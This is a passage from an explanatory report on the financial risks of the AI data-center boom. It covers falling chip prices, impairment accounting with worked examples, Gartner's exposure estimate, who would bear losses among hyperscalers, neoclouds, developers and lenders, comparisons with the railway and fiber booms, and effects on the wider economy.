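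Cheaper computers let companies that build later undercut those that have already built. Suppose the computers for the 200-megawatt campus in the earlier example fall in price from $5.6 billion to $2.8 billion. To earn a 10% return, a new campus then needs only $0.95 billion a year after running costs, down from $1.59 billion. If both campuses cost $1.59 billion a year to run, the new one can charge 20% less. The old campus has to match that price, so its cash after running costs falls by 40%, even though its owner paid full price for the computers.

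Lower returns would mostly mean weak profits and write-downs, and few data centers would close. The campus needs $3.18 billion of revenue a year for a 10% return. With the same running costs, $2.65 billion a year would only give investors their money back. But the owner has already paid for the campus and is better off running it than shutting it as long as annual revenue exceeds $1.59 billion, so customers might hardly notice the investors' losses.

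### A write-down on one data center

An *impairment* is a write-down of an asset that will earn less than its recorded value. Under American accounting rules, the company first adds up the cash it expects from the asset, without any allowance for interest, and compares the total with the recorded value. If the total is lower, the company reduces the recorded value to what a buyer would pay.

For example, if rents fall by 20% two years after the 200-megawatt campus opens, the building and power supply still have to earn $0.31 billion a year to return 10%. That leaves $0.64 billion a year for the computers.

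| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost of the computers | | $5.60 billion |
| Recorded value after two years | Four-sixths of the cost | $3.73 billion |
| Cash expected over the remaining four years | 4 × $0.64 billion | $2.57 billion |
| What a buyer who wants 10% a year would pay | $0.64 billion × 3.17, the four-year annuity factor | $2.04 billion |
| Write-down | $3.73 billion − $2.04 billion | $1.69 billion |

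A 20% fall in rents has cut the recorded value of the computers by 45%. The company reports a loss of $1.69 billion, but no cash leaves its bank account, because it paid for the computers two years earlier.

Later profits then look better, even though nothing about the business has improved. Depreciation on the computers drops from $0.93 billion a year to $0.51 billion, which turns the campus's yearly loss of about $0.1 billion into a profit of $0.3 billion.

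The rules also allow a lot of disappointment before a write-down. If rents fell by only 11%, the expected cash would just match the recorded value, and the company wouldn't have to write anything down. The computers would still return less than 4% a year over their life. A year without impairments therefore doesn't prove that the data centers are earning enough. (Accountants might also test the computers together with the building, which could change the amount.)

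### Gartner's $3.5 trillion

Gartner warns that, by the end of 2030, more than $3.5 trillion of the money companies have put into AI infrastructure could be "exposed to impairment". Gibson adds that the amount could pass $4 trillion through 2032. The warning is based on Gartner's estimate that data-center owners will earn far less than they need for a 12% return.

Gartner's figure is the amount "exposed", which can be larger than the amount lost. With the spending path and asset lives used earlier to check Gartner's revenue requirement, companies would have about $5.6 trillion of AI infrastructure on their books at the end of 2030, with $3.5 trillion in computers and the rest in buildings and power supplies. Gartner's figure is thus as large as the recorded value of all the computers. If companies wrote every one of them down by 45%, as in the example, the loss would be $1.6 trillion, less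 than half of Gartner's figure.

The forecast also assumes that AI providers keep spending at their current pace. If they see poor returns coming and build less in 2028 and 2029, they will have less to write down.

Companies that build products on other firms' AI would also be affected, even if they own no data centers. Gartner warns them about unstable prices and discontinued models, according to Hong. Gartner's Will Sommer, quoted by Dina, expects consolidation because the providers all want to sell everything from computing to finished products, and he thinks they can't all succeed.

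### Who carries the loss

| | Other money to draw on | Costs that are hard to escape | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Advertising, software, retail | Leases and orders already signed | Their shareholders |
| Neoclouds | Very little | Loan repayments | Their shareholders, then lenders |
| AI developers | Cash from investors | Long computing contracts | Their shareholders, then suppliers and lenders |
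| Landlords | Rent from other sites | Construction loans | The owners, then lenders |

#### Hyperscalers

The hyperscalers can absorb the most, but they are no longer paying for everything themselves. These are their results for the third quarter of 2026, as 鲍 reports them:

| Company | Free cash flow |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion |
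| Total | −$26.1 billion |

In May, *Global AI spending to hit $2.59 trillion in 2026, says Gartner forecast* (Gülen, 2026) reported an expected total of about positive $4 billion for the same quarter. Some of the shortfall will not recur, because Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and money tied up in inventory of the AI chips it has begun to sell. Amazon's problem is more persistent, since it used up $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September after bringing in $14.8 billion the year before.

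The four companies haven't reacted by building less. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that they spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They still plan to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

Lenders to the large cloud companies have little to fear for now. According to 中财网, these companies have added $365 billion of debt since late 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Shareholders are more exposed. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its results, the largest one-day drop since it went public. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes a sharp fall in Meta's shares after earnings that had looked strong at first.

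Debt figures also leave out most of what the companies have promised to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. A lease usually appears there only when it begins. The Bank of England's wider measure, which includes debt and commitments off the balance sheet, comes to just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). If AI revenue fell short, a hyperscaler could stop ordering chips within months but would still owe rent on its leases for years.

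#### Neoclouds

Neoclouds would probably fail first. Gartner predicts that over 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030, though that would include companies that competitors buy as well as those that go bankrupt.

Their lenders are already nervous. 董 reports in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* that investors sold off large amounts of bonds from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, in October because of its growing debt. The cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle also rose steeply.

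Some neoclouds use their chips as collateral for loans. A write-down uses no cash, but for these companies it can still cause a cash crisis. If a neocloud owed $2.6 billion on the computers in the example, its debt would now exceed their value by almost $0.6 billion. Depending on the contract, the lender could demand more collateral or early repayment, or refuse to renew the loan. The neocloud would then have to raise money just after its collateral had lost value.

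#### AI developers

A developer such as Anthropic owes its suppliers far more than its customers have promised to pay it. If sales fell short, it would first use up its shareholders' money and then try to renegotiate. Its cloud providers would get their computers back but have to find new customers for them during a slump.

Lenders have taken on some of this risk directly. Epoch AI identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's own computing projects, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. The largest deal came later, in June. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to raise $35 billion, buy AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. The debt belongs to the new company, so it doesn't appear in Anthropic's accounts.

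Broadcom, which makes the chips, guaranteed part of the debt. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the new company owed $20 billion to its safest class of lenders, and the chips sold for $12 billion. Broadcom would have to pay the other $8 billion, while the riskier class of lenders would get nothing. Broadcom's business depends on selling AI chips, so it would probably have to pay just as its sales were falling. Chicago Booth compares Broadcom to the insurers that guaranteed complex bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

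#### Lenders and landlords

Estimates of AI borrowing vary with what they count, but all show a steep rise. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) puts AI-related debt issued worldwide at $599 billion by 29 November, up from $226 billion in all of 2025. A Federal Reserve measure exceeds $680 billion. 董's figure of $368 billion is lower because it covers only bonds from cloud companies and data-center developers through late October. At 6% interest, $599 billion of new debt would cost $36 billion a year, or 13% to 21% of what customers were paying for AI in the third quarter.

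Amazon has issued about $63 billion of bonds in 2026, and Alphabet $45 billion. Weaker borrowers pay higher interest, and yields on some data-center developers' bonds have reached 7.2%, although rating agencies consider those bonds fairly safe. Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine how fast AI develops. If lenders demand much higher rates, companies will have to cut spending even if they still expect the revenue.

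Landlords often borrow 70% to 80% of the value of their buildings. Suppose a landlord owns the building and power supply of the 200-megawatt campus, worth $2.6 billion, and has borrowed $1.95 billion against them. If the tenant leaves and their value falls by 30%, to $1.82 billion, the landlord loses its entire $0.65 billion of equity and the lenders lose $0.13 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that hyperscalers may empty the data centers they lease before the ones they own.

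In some deals the tenant keeps much of this risk. Meta sold 80% of its $30 billion Hyperion project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion, so a fall of just over 10% in the site's value would wipe out the owners' stake. The lenders accepted this because Meta promised to rent the site from 2029 in a series of four-year leases, and to pay the difference if it leaves early and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this arrangement will cost Meta over $5 billion more in interest than ordinary borrowing, but it keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

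PREA Quarterly (2026) reports that deals like this have reduced the danger of many data-center loans coming due at once. The deals don't solve the problem of chips losing value faster than their leases run out.

Bonds, loans and other AI infrastructure debt total about $1.1 trillion, according to an analysis from Chicago Booth. It estimates that in a severe downturn, lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion, roughly 6% to 13% of the total. AI-related shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, at least 100 times as much. Most of the credit losses would fall on private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders that get much of their money from pension plans, university endowments and insurers. Many of these loans rarely trade, so the losses might emerge over years as funds lowered their valuations.

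These are stress test results, with no estimate of how likely they are. The test's private credit figure is a rough estimate because nobody publishes a reliable total.

### Railways and fiber

Critics often compare the AI boom with American railways in the 19th century and fiber-optic networks in the 1990s. Investors in both lost large amounts of money on networks that later became essential. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures show how the booms compare in size:

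| Boom in the United States | Average share of GDP a year | Total, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | About 0.6 |
| Telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | About 0.06 |
| AI data centers, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% | About 0.3 |

The AI boom is projected to be more than four times as large as the fiber boom relative to the economy. It would be more intense than the railway boom but shorter, so it would use about half as much of the country's output in total.

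The Northern Pacific Railway is an example of how investors can lose money on a useful asset. Its banker, Jay Cooke, failed in 1873 and set off a financial panic. The company finished its line to the Pacific anyway, went through several bankruptcies and eventually became part of BNSF, according to Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business*. BNSF still runs trains. The fiber boom ended similarly. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and new owners bought their networks cheaply and kept using them.

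Bankruptcy can help users, because a new owner that bought the assets for 20 cents on the dollar can profit at prices that would have bankrupted the old owner.

AI data centers fit this pattern less well. A fiber cable can go unused for ten years and still serve customers, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. If customers for the 200-megawatt campus arrived six years late, its building and power supply would have 14 years of life left. Its $5.6 billion of computers would be worth little, so a new owner would get about a third of what the first one paid for.

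That third could still be valuable. Someone who bought a site with a working grid connection would avoid waiting several years for one, and the models trained on the old chips would still exist. A data center's computing equipment needs replacing every six years, but its land and buildings last.

Short-lived assets also make a glut end sooner. About a sixth of existing AI computers would wear out each year, so if companies stopped buying new ones, prices would start to recover within a few years. The fiber glut lasted much longer because nothing removed the unused cable. AI investors could therefore lose a larger share of their money than fiber investors did, but surviving companies could see prices recover sooner.

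### Effects on the wider economy

The AI boom adds little to American output for its size. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. This extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and imports don't count toward American GDP.

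Rising share prices make people feel richer, so they spend more. Including this effect, Furman estimates that the boom has raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

If the construction boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Growth of 2% would become 1.5%, well short of a recession. The Federal Reserve has kept interest rates higher than it otherwise would to offset the extra demand, which has held back industries such as housing. Lower rates would therefore limit the slowdown.

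Van Nieuwerburgh and Furman disagree about how much the economy depends on AI. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* quotes the remark "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers", which is based on the finding that AI investment accounted for nearly all growth in late 2025. Furman's estimate is more convincing because it subtracts imports and accounts for what interest rates would have been without the boom. But Furman warns that the estimate comes from a single model. The model also treats a bust as a boom in reverse, but a real crash can be worse if frightened lenders stop lending to healthy companies.

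A fall in share prices is the larger danger. If AI shares lost $10 trillion, American households owned all of them, and households cut spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion. That is about 0.9% of GDP, three times what the construction itself contributes. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in November that disappointing AI returns could cause a large fall in share prices, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

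Furman assumes that about 90% of the spending on computers goes to imports, so a spending cut would hurt the countries that make the equipment more than it would hurt the United States. Chip makers in Taiwan, for example, would lose orders that add little to American GDP.

A bust would probably do little immediate damage to productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI's effects on jobs and productivity had been small so far. Companies that already use AI could keep using it, perhaps at lower prices.

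### Why companies might build anyway

A company can have good reasons to build data centers that will probably lose money. If AI becomes as important as its developers expect, a company without enough computing capacity could lose customers in its existing businesses too. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai said on a July 2024 earnings call that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much.

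Suppose a hyperscaler thinks there is a 30% chance of strong demand for AI and a 70% chance of weak demand. The amounts in the table are invented:

| | Strong demand (30%) | Weak demand (70%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Gains $100 billion | Loses $100 billion | −$40 billion |
| Wait | Loses $300 billion as customers leave | No change | −$90 billion |

Building loses money on average and has a 70% chance of a loss, but waiting is worse. With these amounts, the company should build if it thinks the chance of strong demand is above 20%.

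The hyperscalers would do better if they all waited, because none would lose customers to the others and each would avoid the average loss of $40 billion. But each company would be tempted to build while its competitors waited, and competition law generally prevents them from agreeing to wait. Van Nieuwerburgh cites recent research by Rungcharoenkitkul, which finds that competition for future profits can produce exceptionally large investment even when the outcome is very uncertain.

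A similar argument can justify high share prices. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), Furman points out that Anthropic's valuation makes sense if the company has even a small chance of enormous success. Furman called Tesla a bubble in 2017, and its shares have since risen by about 2,000%.

The weakest part of the competitive case is the assumption that customers who leave won't come back. Furman notes in the same conversation that people can easily switch between chatbots, unlike earlier products such as Facebook, where people wanted to be with everyone else. A company that waited might catch up later by buying cheap computing from bankrupt competitors. If waiting cost only $50 billion when demand was strong, the average loss from waiting would be $15 billion, and waiting would be better than building.

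Krugman doubts that the companies spending the most will get much of the benefit, since the biggest spenders of the dot-com boom didn't. He also suggests, half seriously, that technology billionaires are trying to repeat their earlier successes. Managers who care about winning the race might build even when the calculation favors waiting.

The competitive case for building too much also doesn't apply to lenders. A hyperscaler that overbuilds may protect a valuable search or software business, and its shareholders will gain if AI succeeds. A lender to a neocloud at 7% earns at most 7%, however successful AI becomes, and can lose most of the loan if AI disappoints.
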